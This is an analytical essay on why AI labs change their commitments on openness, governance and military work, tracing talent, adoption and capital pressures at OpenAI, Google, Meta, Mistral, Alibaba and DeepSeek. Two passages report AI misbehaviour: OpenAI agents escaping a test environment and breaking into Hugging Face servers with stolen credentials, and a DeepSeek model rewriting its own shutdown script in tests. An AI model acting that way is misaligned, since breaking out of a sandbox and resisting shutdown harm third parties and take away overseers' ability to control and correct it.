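| Resource dependence | They change to suit compute suppliers, especially if the lab has few to choose from. The lab also looks for other ways to reduce its dependence. | The lab defies a supplier it cannot replace and makes no attempt to find another. |
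| Life-cycle stakeholder theory | They change when the lab reaches a stage with new critical needs, and most abruptly if its survival seems in danger. | Labs at the same stage favour quite different groups. |
| Stakeholder salience | They change when a supplier with power and an accepted claim presses for an answer. | The lab changes them when nobody is pressing it, or ignores an urgent demand from such a supplier. |
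| Organizational ecology | Promises about mission and control mostly stay, and new labs bring in new ones. A lab that changes its core anyway is more likely to fail. | Established labs often change their core promises and fail no more often than others. |
| Decoupling | The published wording stays while daily practice changes. | Practice continues to match the old wording, or the lab openly rewrites it. |
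| Amoral drift | They weaken in favour of profit whichever resource is scarce, and fastest where essential staff and suppliers hold equity. | The lab adopts stricter promises that reduce its profits, and keeps them. |

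## Talent: promises that attract and keep researchers

In late 2015 OpenAI's founders had pledges of money but almost no staff. On 22 November, less than three weeks before the launch, Greg Brockman, the future chief technology officer, sent Elon Musk a draft of the announcement. He thought it "mostly important that our messaging appeals to the research community", or at least to the people they wanted to hire. On 8 December Musk wrote that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent." *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* contains both messages.

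OpenAI (2015) published the announcement, with its promises about research and patents, on 11 December. The drafts of 8 December contained an admission that the pay was low compared with other offers. The published text omitted this but kept the hope that OpenAI's goal and structure were "what matters most to the best in the field".

Brockman approached ten leading researchers with offers at a fraction of what Google or Microsoft would have paid, and nine accepted, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). The article attributes this to OpenAI's non-profit status and its charter, which promised to avoid a reckless race. The charter can't have attracted anyone in 2015, because OpenAI published it in April 2018. Money also played a larger part than the article suggests. On launch day Sam Altman heard that DeepMind was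 preparing "massive counteroffers" and proposed a pay rise for everyone. The next day OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked each person to promise to ignore all counteroffers.

### The email of January 2016

Three weeks after the launch, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis wrote to Musk that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might make the world more dangerous. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever answered 48 minutes later with the email in which he defended sharing everything "for recruitment purposes" until AI was closer to being built, and Musk replied only "Yup". Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the exchange.

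No other known document supports the scarcity claim so directly. Writing privately, OpenAI's research director named the resource and the promise that would attract it, and said the arrangement was temporary. Other emails show the shortage independently of the promise. In February 2016 Sutskever wrote that OpenAI could not yet build AI because it lacked key ideas, and that "powerful ideas are produced by top people". He added that large computer clusters were well worth having but less important. Sutskever was in a position to know how much OpenAI would gain from more of each resource, so his comparison is close to a ranking of their shadow prices.

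The email is weaker evidence about why the founders made the promise, since Sutskever wrote it after the announcement. Musk's message of 8 December came before it, but concerns the announcement as a whole and doesn't mention publishing. The founders also had reservations about openness from the beginning. In June 2015 Altman expected "an ongoing conversation" about which work to open-source, and in November he proposed a bylaw requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. The announcement mentioned neither, which made the promise more attractive to researchers. But these reservations suggest that OpenAI did not invent its later worry about risk as an excuse once it wanted to close.

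Sutskever gave safety as the reason for becoming less open, and didn't write that OpenAI would stop sharing when it had enough researchers. Brockman gave the same reason in March 2016, when a *Wired* fact checker asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. He wrote in a draft answer that doing so was the best approach in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. He didn't mention recruitment. In a post answering Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) quoted Sutskever's email to show that Musk had accepted the plan to become less open, and ended the quotation just before the words about recruitment.

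### What researchers will pay to publish

A promise to publish can attract researchers only if they value publishing enough to give up something for it. Measuring this is difficult because firms that allow publishing may also hire better scientists. Imagine a strong scientist with offers of $100,000 from a firm that allows publishing and $120,000 from one that forbids it, and a weaker scientist with offers of $70,000 and $84,000 from two firms with the same policies. Each would have to give up a sixth of the higher salary to publish. But if the strong scientist takes the job that allows publishing and the weaker one takes the job that forbids it, a salary survey will show that the job that allows publishing pays $16,000 more.

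In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern compared the job offers that individual postdoctoral biologists received before they accepted one. Firms that let scientists pursue and publish their own research offered the same person lower pay, a discount that later writers usually put at about 20 to 25%. The discount persisted when Stern left out academic jobs, but it depended on comparing offers to the same scientist.

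Williams (2015), in *Scientific workforce*, explains that Stern's discount combines two effects. Scientists' taste for publishing lowers their pay, but a firm that takes part in open science may become more productive and share the gains with its staff, which raises pay. Because the second effect offsets part of the first, scientists may value publishing more than the discount suggests.

Scientists also differ widely in how much they value publishing, which averages don't show. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept at firms that differed only in their publishing policy. Many cared little about publishing, and some saw it as a burden, but more able scientists generally wanted more money to give it up. A lab could therefore avoid paying for secrecy by hiring people who don't mind it, but it would probably lose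 some of the best candidates. The survey asked life scientists about hypothetical jobs, so AI researchers with real offers may behave differently.

Nobody seems to have repeated Stern's study with AI researchers, but OpenAI's emails allow a rough comparison. Its standard new offer in February 2016 was a $175,000 salary and a $125,000 bonus. One candidate, Andrew Tulloch, was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook, much of it in shares, so those terms meant a pay cut of more than 60%. He was close to accepting but worried about the size of the cut, and Musk responded, "Let's go higher."

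That gap is far larger than Stern's discount, and the right to publish can't explain it, because Facebook let its researchers publish too. Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI research, described open research as one of the ways he attracted people, according to Business Insider's *Apple is finally going to start publishing its AI research*. OpenAI's promise to publish probably matched what its main competitors offered, while the non-profit mission, the other founders and the chance to start something new had to make up for the lower pay.

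Apple is a better test of publishing itself. It had plenty of money but forbade its AI researchers to publish, and Fortune (2016) reported that this hurt its ability to attract the best people. Yuhuai Wu, a student Apple had tried to recruit, told BuzzFeed News that his biggest worry was whether he could remain visible in the research community. In February 2016 Brockman believed that Apple was offering people $550,000 in cash and that nobody good was accepting. In December Apple's new director of AI research, Russ Salakhutdinov, announced in a speech that the company would start publishing to attract and retain researchers (SiliconANGLE, *Apple to start publishing its artificial intelligence research*, 2016). As the scarcity claim predicts, Apple relaxed a long-standing policy to get the resource it lacked.

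The years that followed are harder to reconcile with the idea that researchers always obtain more openness when they are scarcer. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) used census records to follow 42,000 AI researchers in the United States. The annual earnings of the top 1% in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, adjusted for inflation. Academics who moved permanently to industry published 65% fewer papers a year, and their earnings rose 63% relative to those of similar people who changed jobs within academia.

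*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) compares authors whose papers a leading AI conference accepted with similar authors whose papers it rejected. An acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of six large technology firms by about 3 percentage points within a year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the next two. Five years after such a move, researchers were publishing 57% less than those who had taken tenure-track jobs. A student needs papers more than an established scientist does, so a lab that hires established scientists can more easily keep their later work secret. Neither study isolates the effect of a publishing ban, because a researcher who moves to industry also gets a different job, more computing power and different colleagues.

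### Google's pledge on weapons

Employees can also push their employer into promises it had not planned to make. In 2017 Google took a contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Staff found out in early 2018, and about 4,000 of them eventually signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". Around a dozen resigned. In June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract, and a few days later Pichai published the company's AI Principles. They ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms, but left Google free to work with armed forces on matters such as cybersecurity and training.

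The signatories were under 5% of Google's workforce, and very few of them left. They succeeded partly because the concession cost Google little. The contract was reportedly worth about $9 million to Google at first, when its parent company had annual revenue of over $100 billion, although executives hoped much more military work would follow. Google had plenty of money and chips but was competing hard for AI researchers, so the pledge fits the scarcity claim well. Bad publicity, which arrived at the same time as the letter, was another reason to make the pledge.

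Google removed the pledge on 4 February 2025. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote in a joint post that democracies should lead in AI development and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together on AI that supports national security.

Most employees had less leverage by then. Google had cut about 12,000 jobs in January 2023, and in April 2024 it dismissed dozens of people over a protest against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. Later that year, about 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter asking it to end its military contracts, without success. Leading AI researchers were still scarce, though, and more expensive than ever. Those who had lost leverage were mainly ordinary engineers, who had supplied most of the signatures in 2018.

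Other causes are enough to explain the removal. OpenAI had dropped its blanket ban on military use in January 2024, and in November 2024 Meta opened its Llama models to US defence agencies while Anthropic began supplying them through the contractor Palantir. These labs lacked different resources but all moved toward military work within about a year, which points to a common cause, such as growing military demand. A new US administration had also taken office two weeks before Google's change. If the staff's weaker position had been decisive, Google could have dropped the pledge after the 2023 layoffs. Their weaker position probably made the decision easier but did not prompt it.

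### When OpenAI's staff overruled the board

OpenAI's employees were in a much stronger position when the board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 eventually signed a letter threatening to join him at Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. Altman returned within five days. The company then replaced the safety-focused directors mainly with prominent people from government and the technology sector, as *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* recounts.

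In 2015, OpenAI's founders offered researchers a promise in place of high pay: a non-profit board would have the final say over the company. Eight years later, the staff used their scarcity to defeat that promise. The case confirms that the holders of a scarce resource can defeat a formal promise. But it doesn't show a promise changing because a different resource had become scarce, since researchers were no less important to OpenAI than before.

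The threat also depended on Microsoft's job offer, which let employees leave together and keep working on the same problems. Without it, each employee would have had to wonder whether colleagues would leave too.

Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three safety researchers fired by OpenAI, had no such power in the autumn of 2026. The Wall Street Journal first reported their dismissal on 1 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). A week later, they published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies denying that they had mishandled sensitive information.

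In July, a group of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with it. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

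OpenAI gave a different account, announcing on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Chan (2026) notes in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company gave few details. The researchers feared that how OpenAI had talked about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to disagree openly, and they urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in.

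The public record doesn't show who is right. If OpenAI's account is correct, the case is about confidentiality and has little bearing on its safety commitments. If the researchers are right, OpenAI was willing to lose people with rare skills and to discourage others like them from joining. The company evidently judged that it could manage without these three, but safety researchers in general may still have been hard to find. Better evidence of that would be whether other safety staff left over the following year and whether OpenAI had to pay more to replace them.

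### Safety as a reason to join

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that the demand for researchers can improve safety across the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice it has adopted. He asks those who accept an offer to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He calls this process a "Race to the Top" and admits that commercial competition works against it.

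The need for talent would then give labs a reason to adopt safety commitments as well as openness, and would explain some of the copying between labs. If Amodei is right, we would expect labs to copy the practices that candidates mention, not simply those of respected rivals, and the labs losing the most candidates to do so first.

His evidence is hard to assess. In this passage he names no practice, gives no count of the candidates who mentioned one, and says that rivals were interested but not that they adopted it. He is also recruiting for the company he praises. Because he asks new staff to give the reason, rivals may hear it even from people whose choice it didn't decide. The labs could settle much of this by publishing why candidates refuse their offers, broken down by year and competitor.

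Even if a safety policy helps a lab recruit, the effect changes once every lab has one. Suppose a lab attracts ten more good candidates a year because it is the only one with such a policy. When all its rivals adopt the policy, that advantage disappears. A lab that then drops the policy alone loses candidates to the others, so each has a reason to keep it. But if all the labs weaken it at about the same time, none loses candidates to a stricter competitor. Recruitment can therefore discourage a single lab from retreating from a commitment, but it does much less to prevent an industry-wide retreat.

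The available retention figures are consistent with Amodei's account but can't confirm it. The recruiting company Pin cites a 2025 analysis by the investment firm SignalFire in which Anthropic's two-year retention rate was 80%, compared with 67% at OpenAI, even though Anthropic paid meaningfully less. Google DeepMind's rate was nearly as high, at 78%, although it has not centred its recruiting on safety in the same way. Anthropic's shares were also rising fast, which gave employees with unvested shares a financial reason to stay. A better test would follow people who had offers from two labs at once, as Stern did, and check whether they accepted less money from the lab with stricter commitments.

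### When the offers become very large

Fortune (2025) described companies courting AI doctoral students with huge pay packages. The top offers in the market were much larger. In June 2025 Altman said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and Meta's technology chief replied that such offers applied to only a very small number of leadership roles.

How much a lab's principles help it recruit as pay rises depends on how researchers value them. Take someone who would have accepted OpenAI's $300,000 in 2016 over $800,000 elsewhere. If the principles were worth a fixed $500,000 to this person, a lab with the same principles would now need to offer $99.5 million to compete with $100 million, and the principles would hardly matter. If the person would give up the same proportion of any offer, $37.5 million would be enough, and the principles would save the lab $62.5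 million, compared with $500,000 in 2016. Someone who already has more money than they can use might join for much less.

Large offers should also draw away the researchers who care least about a lab's commitments first, leaving people who are more likely to object if the lab breaks its word. Their objections could strengthen a commitment if enough of them are hard to replace. But in most cases the lab still has to find tens of millions of dollars for each researcher it wants to keep. In 2015 a promise to publish and a non-profit mission could make up for part of a salary, but ten years later a lab that relied on its principles to recruit also needed investors.

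## Adoption: why labs open and close their models

Meta had large advertising profits, its own data centres and a respected research group when it began releasing its Llama models in 2023, but it lacked people using its AI. ChatGPT had reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, according to Harrison and colleagues, and Meta had nothing comparable. None of the four resources explains well why a company in that position would give its models away, so users and developers may be a fifth.

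Because a longer list makes lucky fits more likely, adoption should join it only if it explains decisions that the other four do not.

### What a lab gains by giving a model away

A lab that releases a model's weights loses some customers, because other companies can run the same model and charge less. Let $R$ be what the lab could earn from the model if only it could run it, $f$ the share of those sales it would lose by releasing the weights, and $B$ the value to the lab of wider use. Releasing the weights pays when

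$$B > fR.$$

Suppose releasing a model's weights would lose a lab 30% of its earnings from the model but bring wider use worth $50 million. A leading lab that would otherwise earn $1 billion would lose $300 million, while a lab that is behind and would otherwise earn $20 million would lose $6 million. Only the lab that is behind would gain from releasing its weights.

The benefit $B$ comes from several sources. Developers who build on a model write tools for it, find its faults and make it run on cheaper machines, and the lab can use their improvements. If enough developers do this, the model becomes a standard, and the lab's next model has developers ready to use it. Free models also push down rivals' prices. TechCentral.ie reported in August 2026 that cheap open models from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot had led American companies to lower their prices.

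Few developers will adopt a free model when a better one is also free. A lab therefore gains most from opening its model when that model is worse than the best paid models but better than the best free ones. A lab whose model is also worse than the best free ones loses little by opening it, but gains little too.

### Meta opens, closes and opens again

In February 2023, Meta released the first Llama to researchers only, and the weights leaked about a week later. Hobbyists soon had it running on an ordinary MacBook and on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, as Scott Logic's *The Rise of Open Weights* recounts. In a memo leaked that May, a Google engineer wrote that Meta had gained "an entire planet's worth of free labor". In July, Meta let almost any developer use Llama 2 commercially, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask for a licence, so Meta could refuse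 its largest competitors.

Mark Zuckerberg explained the policy in a July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He wrote that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model", so releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue ($fR$ was close to zero, in the terms used above). He also complained that Apple's rules had restricted what Meta could build for phones, and he did not want to depend on a competitor's closed AI in the same way. Resource dependence theory predicts this motive, although the dependence he feared had not yet happened.

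The essay said Meta was committed to open-source AI but didn't say which models it would release. Three months earlier, Zuckerberg had told Dwarkesh Patel in a podcast interview that Meta had not committed to releasing everything, and would hold back a model if its abilities made release irresponsible. In his letter of 30 July 2025, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took this as a sign that Meta might scale back its open releases. Given the earlier interview, the letter was less of a break than it seemed.

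Meta closed its main model on 8 April 2026, when it launched Muse Spark as a proprietary model. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) described it as a clean break from Llama, which had received a "middling reaction", and reported that Zuckerberg also promised new open models. Meta withheld the weights citing safety, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*. Meta was behind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the time, and a lab in that position would be expected to keep its main model open.

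Meta now wanted to sell access. It soon offered Muse Spark 1.1 to developers at a lower price than most comparable models. *Meta Sparks A Price War* points out that Meta can subsidize such prices with its advertising revenue. A low price is another way to win users, and it leaves the lab in control of the model.

On 10 August 2026 Zuckerberg changed course again, writing in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* that the company would "resume releasing some open source models" now that its new AI lab was up and running. Meta released Muse Glimmer, which runs on a personal computer, the same day. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta also promised to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks". Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, suggested that Meta was trying to regain momentum after its models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and thought openness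 would also give it a political argument for government support. In his essay, Zuckerberg did ask Washington to relax its stance on training one model on another's outputs.

Meta kept this promise on 15 October, when *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a model with 816 billion parameters, under a licence that let many developers, but not all, use it for free. Muse Spark 1.2 had been Meta's most advanced model on the market when Zuckerberg made the promise, but three days before the open release, Meta launched a stronger series, described in *Muse Wonder* (2026), through its paid service.

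The sales explanation fits Meta's refusal in April and release in October better than the safety explanation does, since Meta opened the older model once it had a better one to sell. Safety could also explain both decisions, because Meta gave the open version extra safety training and found that it met the company's thresholds. But Zuckerberg announced the release two months before Meta published that result, and he gave an organizational reason for the timing.

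### Mistral and Alibaba divide their models

Mistral started by giving away a small model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023, when the company was a few months old and had nothing to sell. In February 2024 it launched Mistral Large, which it ranked second to GPT-4 among models available through a paid service, but did not release the weights. It announced a partnership with Microsoft the same day. Users objected that a company known for openness had closed its best model.

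Mistral's split between free and paid models changed during 2025. It kept Medium 3 closed in May but released Mistral Large 3, its new flagship, in December for anyone to use commercially. By then strong Chinese models were free to download, so a closed Mistral model would have been harder to sell. Mistral had also raised €1.7 billion in September, so it may have needed the sales less. Adoption and capital could both explain the change, and without internal documents nobody can say which mattered more.

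Mistral can also earn money from a model whose weights are public, because some companies will pay for help running it on their own machines. *Why OpenAI caved to open-source* (Goldman, 2025) gives the examples of a financial firm that wants to keep customer data on its own systems and a manufacturer that wants AI in equipment with no internet connection. A lab with many such customers loses a smaller share of its sales when it releases a model.

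Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, has another source of income. It has released the weights of most of its Qwen models, including the Qwen3 family in April 2025, and developers who adopt them may rent Alibaba's computers to run them. But in September 2025 it withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max, the largest model of that generation, and sold access to it through its cloud. Alibaba's plans to sell the larger model can explain the difference, but its market position can't, because it was behind the leading American labs both times.

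### DeepSeek and the shortage of chips

In July 2024, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese publication 36Kr why the company releases its models openly. He said that a closed model offers only temporary protection when the technology changes so quickly, so DeepSeek's real advantage was its team. He argued that engineers take pride in having others follow their work, and that sharing it makes a company more attractive to them. He also said that DeepSeek's problem was the American embargo on advanced chips and had never been money.

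The first two steps of the test therefore give mismatched results. By Liang's account, DeepSeek's scarce resource was compute, but he expected openness to please researchers, who could not supply it. If a lab's commitments simply favoured whoever held its scarcest resource, DeepSeek would have had no particular reason to open its models.

The chip shortage may still have reduced the income labs gave up by opening their models. A lab that can serve only two-thirds of its potential customers loses no income when the remaining third run the model elsewhere. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and within weeks it was so short of servers that it had to stop accepting new payments for its developer service. According to Scott Logic, R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tests at about a thirtieth of the price. DeepSeek had too few chips to serve everyone who then wanted the model, though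 it may have had enough to train it, so Scott Logic's statement that DeepSeek lacked neither compute nor money may be true of training.

The strain continued in late 2026. In *压力给到梁文锋一边了*, a report for the Chinese business site Huxiu, 宋 (2026) writes that DeepSeek charged double its off-peak price at peak times, and that users were again discussing a shortage of computing power. On 4 November, DeepSeek's official developer service processed about 92 trillion tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write.

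Money had meanwhile become more important to DeepSeek. It took its first outside investment, about 51 billion yuan, in the spring of 2026, and a second round had reached 100 billion by October, according to 孔 (2026), in *半年融资1500亿元，“技术理想主义者”梁文锋，被资本追着跑*. The company was also preparing to list its shares. Yet it has continued to release its models, which is not what we would expect if investors push labs to close them. On 20 October it also published DeepInfer, the software that runs its own large-scale services. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Open-Sources New Inference Framework to Help AGI Arrive Faster* quotes a DeepSeek engineer as saying that the opponent in AI is time, not other developers.

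The first formal limit came on 3 December 2026, when DeepSeek published a risk policy that reaffirmed open weights but required separate approval for a model's online service and for the release of its weights. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) highlights the restrictions on the strongest models. To decide whether to release one, DeepSeek will compare it with the best model already available for download and with the leading closed models, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The same two comparisons determine how many users a release would attract. A model far better than anything downloadable would win the most developers and could also add the most danger, so the policy is likely to restrict the releases that would help adoption most.

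There was a real safety concern behind the policy. About a week earlier, the research group Concordia AI had reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's safeguards and in 12% with them. Someone who downloads the weights doesn't get those safeguards. But the policy came shortly before the planned share listing and less than two months after China's commerce ministry proposed approvals for sharing frontier models abroad. Brand and Lambert (2026) note in *Latest open artifacts (#25)* that open-source technology would receive automatic approval under that proposal. The policy's timing is consistent with concern about risk, investors or government. DeepSeek has not yet withheld a model under the policy.

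### OpenAI closes and partly returns

OpenAI's record shows the opposite pattern. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2 but released only a small version, saying people could use the full model to produce deceptive text. It released larger versions in stages and the full model's weights in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The safety explanation is more credible here than in any of OpenAI's later decisions, because OpenAI had no paid language model to protect and did release the full model. Critics, however, suspected a publicity stunt. Harrison and colleagues quote the disinformation researcher Britt Paris, who thought OpenAI was trying to "capitalize off of panic around AI".

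By 2020 OpenAI had something to sell. It published a detailed paper on GPT-3 but kept the weights and charged for access. When it announced the service that June, it said it was not releasing the models because sales would pay for its research, few outsiders could run such large models, and it could cut off people who misused them. Microsoft later bought an exclusive licence to GPT-3.

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the technical details as well. The company cited both competition and safety, but its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". He expected that to change. His statement is unusually direct evidence of a competitive motive, because he was playing down the more flattering reason. OpenAI was ahead of its rivals at the time, and a full description would have helped them catch up.

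DeepSeek's success changed that calculation. In January 2025 Sam Altman said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source, and on 31 March he announced it would release an open-weight model. OpenAI had just raised $40 billion, and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. The company didn't lack investors or users, but it had nothing to offer customers who needed to run a model themselves. Naveen Rao of the software company Databricks told Goldman that OpenAI would lose influence and outside innovation if it ignored the open-source community.

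Before DeepSeek's release, OpenAI had also argued that Chinese firms would use its open models to improve their own. That argument became much weaker once a Chinese firm was giving away a comparable model. The commercial case for secrecy weakened at the same time and for the same reason, so we can't tell from the date of the change which mattered more.

OpenAI's choice of models to release is more informative. It published two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025, and launched the far stronger GPT-5 as a closed product two days later. To test the danger, its researchers retrained the larger open model for harmful work in biology and computer hacking. They found that it stayed below OpenAI's threshold for high risk and added little to what other open models could already do. Either a safety rule or a plan to protect GPT-5's sales would have led OpenAI to release a model of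 about this strength.

### Weights without documentation

People can run an open-weight model without knowing how the lab made it. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures openness more broadly. It scores each developer on 100 yes-or-no questions about its main model, covering the data, labour and computing power used to build it, the model itself, and its use after release. The score is the number of questions on which the developer discloses enough information.

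The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40 in December 2025. The researchers relied on published information for the first edition and asked companies for reports for the second, which prompted new disclosures. For the third, they changed many of the questions and added less open companies, including xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The average for the nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025 fell only from 55 to 49, so about two-thirds of the apparent decline came from the change in which companies were included.

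Individual companies' scores changed much more. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, while IBM rose from 64 to 95. In 2025 DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, both below Anthropic's 46, although Anthropic has never released the weights of a Claude model. The adoption explanation would lead us to expect this, because developers need the weights to use a model, but a full account of its training data would mostly help competitors and people considering a copyright suit.

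Having more users can even make a lab slower to share its work. Nathan Lambert, who builds fully open models at the Allen Institute for AI, writes in Interconnects' *Transparency and (shifting) priority stacks* that he no longer rushes to publish every result, because a release takes more work to support as more people use it. Openness is still his first priority. He argues that OpenAI, by contrast, had come to put ChatGPT ahead of transparency, and that its planned open model did not change that.

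### Does being behind predict openness?

Ten prominent decisions allow a rough comparison of two simple rules. The first is that labs release models when behind and withhold them when ahead. The second is that labs withhold whatever they mainly want to sell and release the rest.

| Decision | Was the lab behind? | Main product for sale? | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 (March 2023) | No | Yes | Withheld |
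| Anthropic, first Claude (March 2023) | Yes | Yes | Withheld |
| Meta, Llama 2 (July 2023) | Yes | No | Released |
| Mistral, 7B (September 2023) | Yes | No | Released |
| Mistral, Large (February 2024) | Yes | Yes | Withheld |
| DeepSeek, R1 (January 2025) | Slightly | Yes | Released |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss (August 2025) | No | No | Released |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-Max (September 2025) | Yes | Yes | Withheld |
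| Meta, Muse Spark (April 2026) | Yes | Soon to be | Withheld |
| Meta, Muse Spark Open (October 2026) | Yes | No | Released |

The rule about being behind fits five of the ten cases, no better than chance. Being behind still seems close to necessary for openness, since every model that a lab released openly was weaker than the best closed model of its day, but it is far from sufficient. The rule about sales fits nine cases, if we count Muse Spark as a product Meta was preparing to sell. The exception is DeepSeek's R1, which the shortage of servers may explain.

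That score flatters the second rule, because hindsight shaped both the rule and the choice of ten famous cases.

None of the original four resources explains the cases in the table as well. Talent fits DeepSeek's explanation of its own policy, but Meta closed Muse Spark when leading researchers were more expensive than ever. A need for capital could explain why OpenAI and Mistral kept models closed to sell them, but Meta had plenty of money when it closed Muse Spark, and DeepSeek stayed open while raising capital. Compute mainly helps explain DeepSeek's choices. Regulatory goodwill doesn't easily explain why Meta released Llama 2 more widely than Llama a month after two US senators criticized it over the Llama leak.

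Adoption should count as a fifth resource because it explains why Meta and OpenAI gave away models when they had plenty of money. It doesn't explain which models they gave away, and a lab can also win users with a closed model that is free or cheap, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. Predicting which models a lab will open therefore also requires considering what it plans to sell.

DeepSeek's next flagship model will test the rule about sales better than any past case, because the rule was proposed before the outcome was known. 宋 notes that by mid-November 2026, nearly seven months after launching V4, DeepSeek had not released a new top model. The next one will be its first developed largely with outside investors' money. If DeepSeek has enough chips to serve its customers and still releases the weights, the rule will have failed.

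## Capital: how the need for money reshaped governance

Investors in an ordinary company can receive an uncapped share of its profits, vote for its board, and expect the directors to put shareholders first. An AI lab's legal structure can deny its investors any of these rights. A lab that caps investors' returns or gives a charity the final say promises to put the public ahead of investors. If it later lifts the cap, it favors investors over the public. If the scarcity claim is right, we should expect labs to drop such limits when they need more money than they can raise under them.

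Directors' duties can matter as much as profits. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the law professor Stavros Gadinis on Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter. Gadinis said that even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to run the platform, their duty to shareholders would have obliged them to accept his offer because it was so far above their advisers' valuation of the company. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed the public's interest against the price.

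### The missing billion

OpenAI's founders first planned to raise $100 million. In November 2015, Musk told them this would sound "hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He proposed announcing $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors did not give. OpenAI then announced commitments of that amount. According to OpenAI, by March 2024 the non-profit had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, or about $135 million in total.

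The shortfall did little harm at first. OpenAI had 55 employees in July 2017. At its standard offer of $300,000, they would have cost about $16.5 million a year, so $135 million could have paid them for eight years. Donors received no shares or claim on profits, which let OpenAI say in its founding announcement that it was "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", a promise it could easily keep while salaries were its main expense.

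### Musk's terms

OpenAI needed more money because it needed more computers. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk and Greg Brockman that OpenAI had to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible. He estimated that they would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year, and he expected hardware spending to grow exponentially after that. He believed less than $10 billion of hardware would ultimately be enough to build AI with human-level abilities. He called funding "the biggest piece that's outside of our direct control". The next day Brockman reported that Musk thought the non-profit had been right early on but might not be now, and that he and Sutskever agreed. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* contains these messages.

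OpenAI's leaders privately identified the shortage of capital and linked it to the lab's legal form twenty months before they changed that form. The lab was also short of people. In the same message, Sutskever described it as "bottlenecked by number of smart people trying out ideas", and Brockman later wrote that OpenAI was losing people almost solely over pay. A for-profit company could offer shares to both investors and employees, so the change would ease both shortages.

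By late August Brockman and Sutskever wanted to raise between $200 million and $1 billion for a new company. Musk wanted more than half of its equity, the right to appoint four directors, and initial control, though he expected his influence to shrink to about a quarter as the board grew to sixteen. On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever told him that the structure would leave him a path to "unilateral absolute control" over the most powerful AI, and that they had been careless not to object sooner. They admitted that the thought of their own financial returns had kept them quiet. Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to stay. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, covered salaries and running costs in the meantime.

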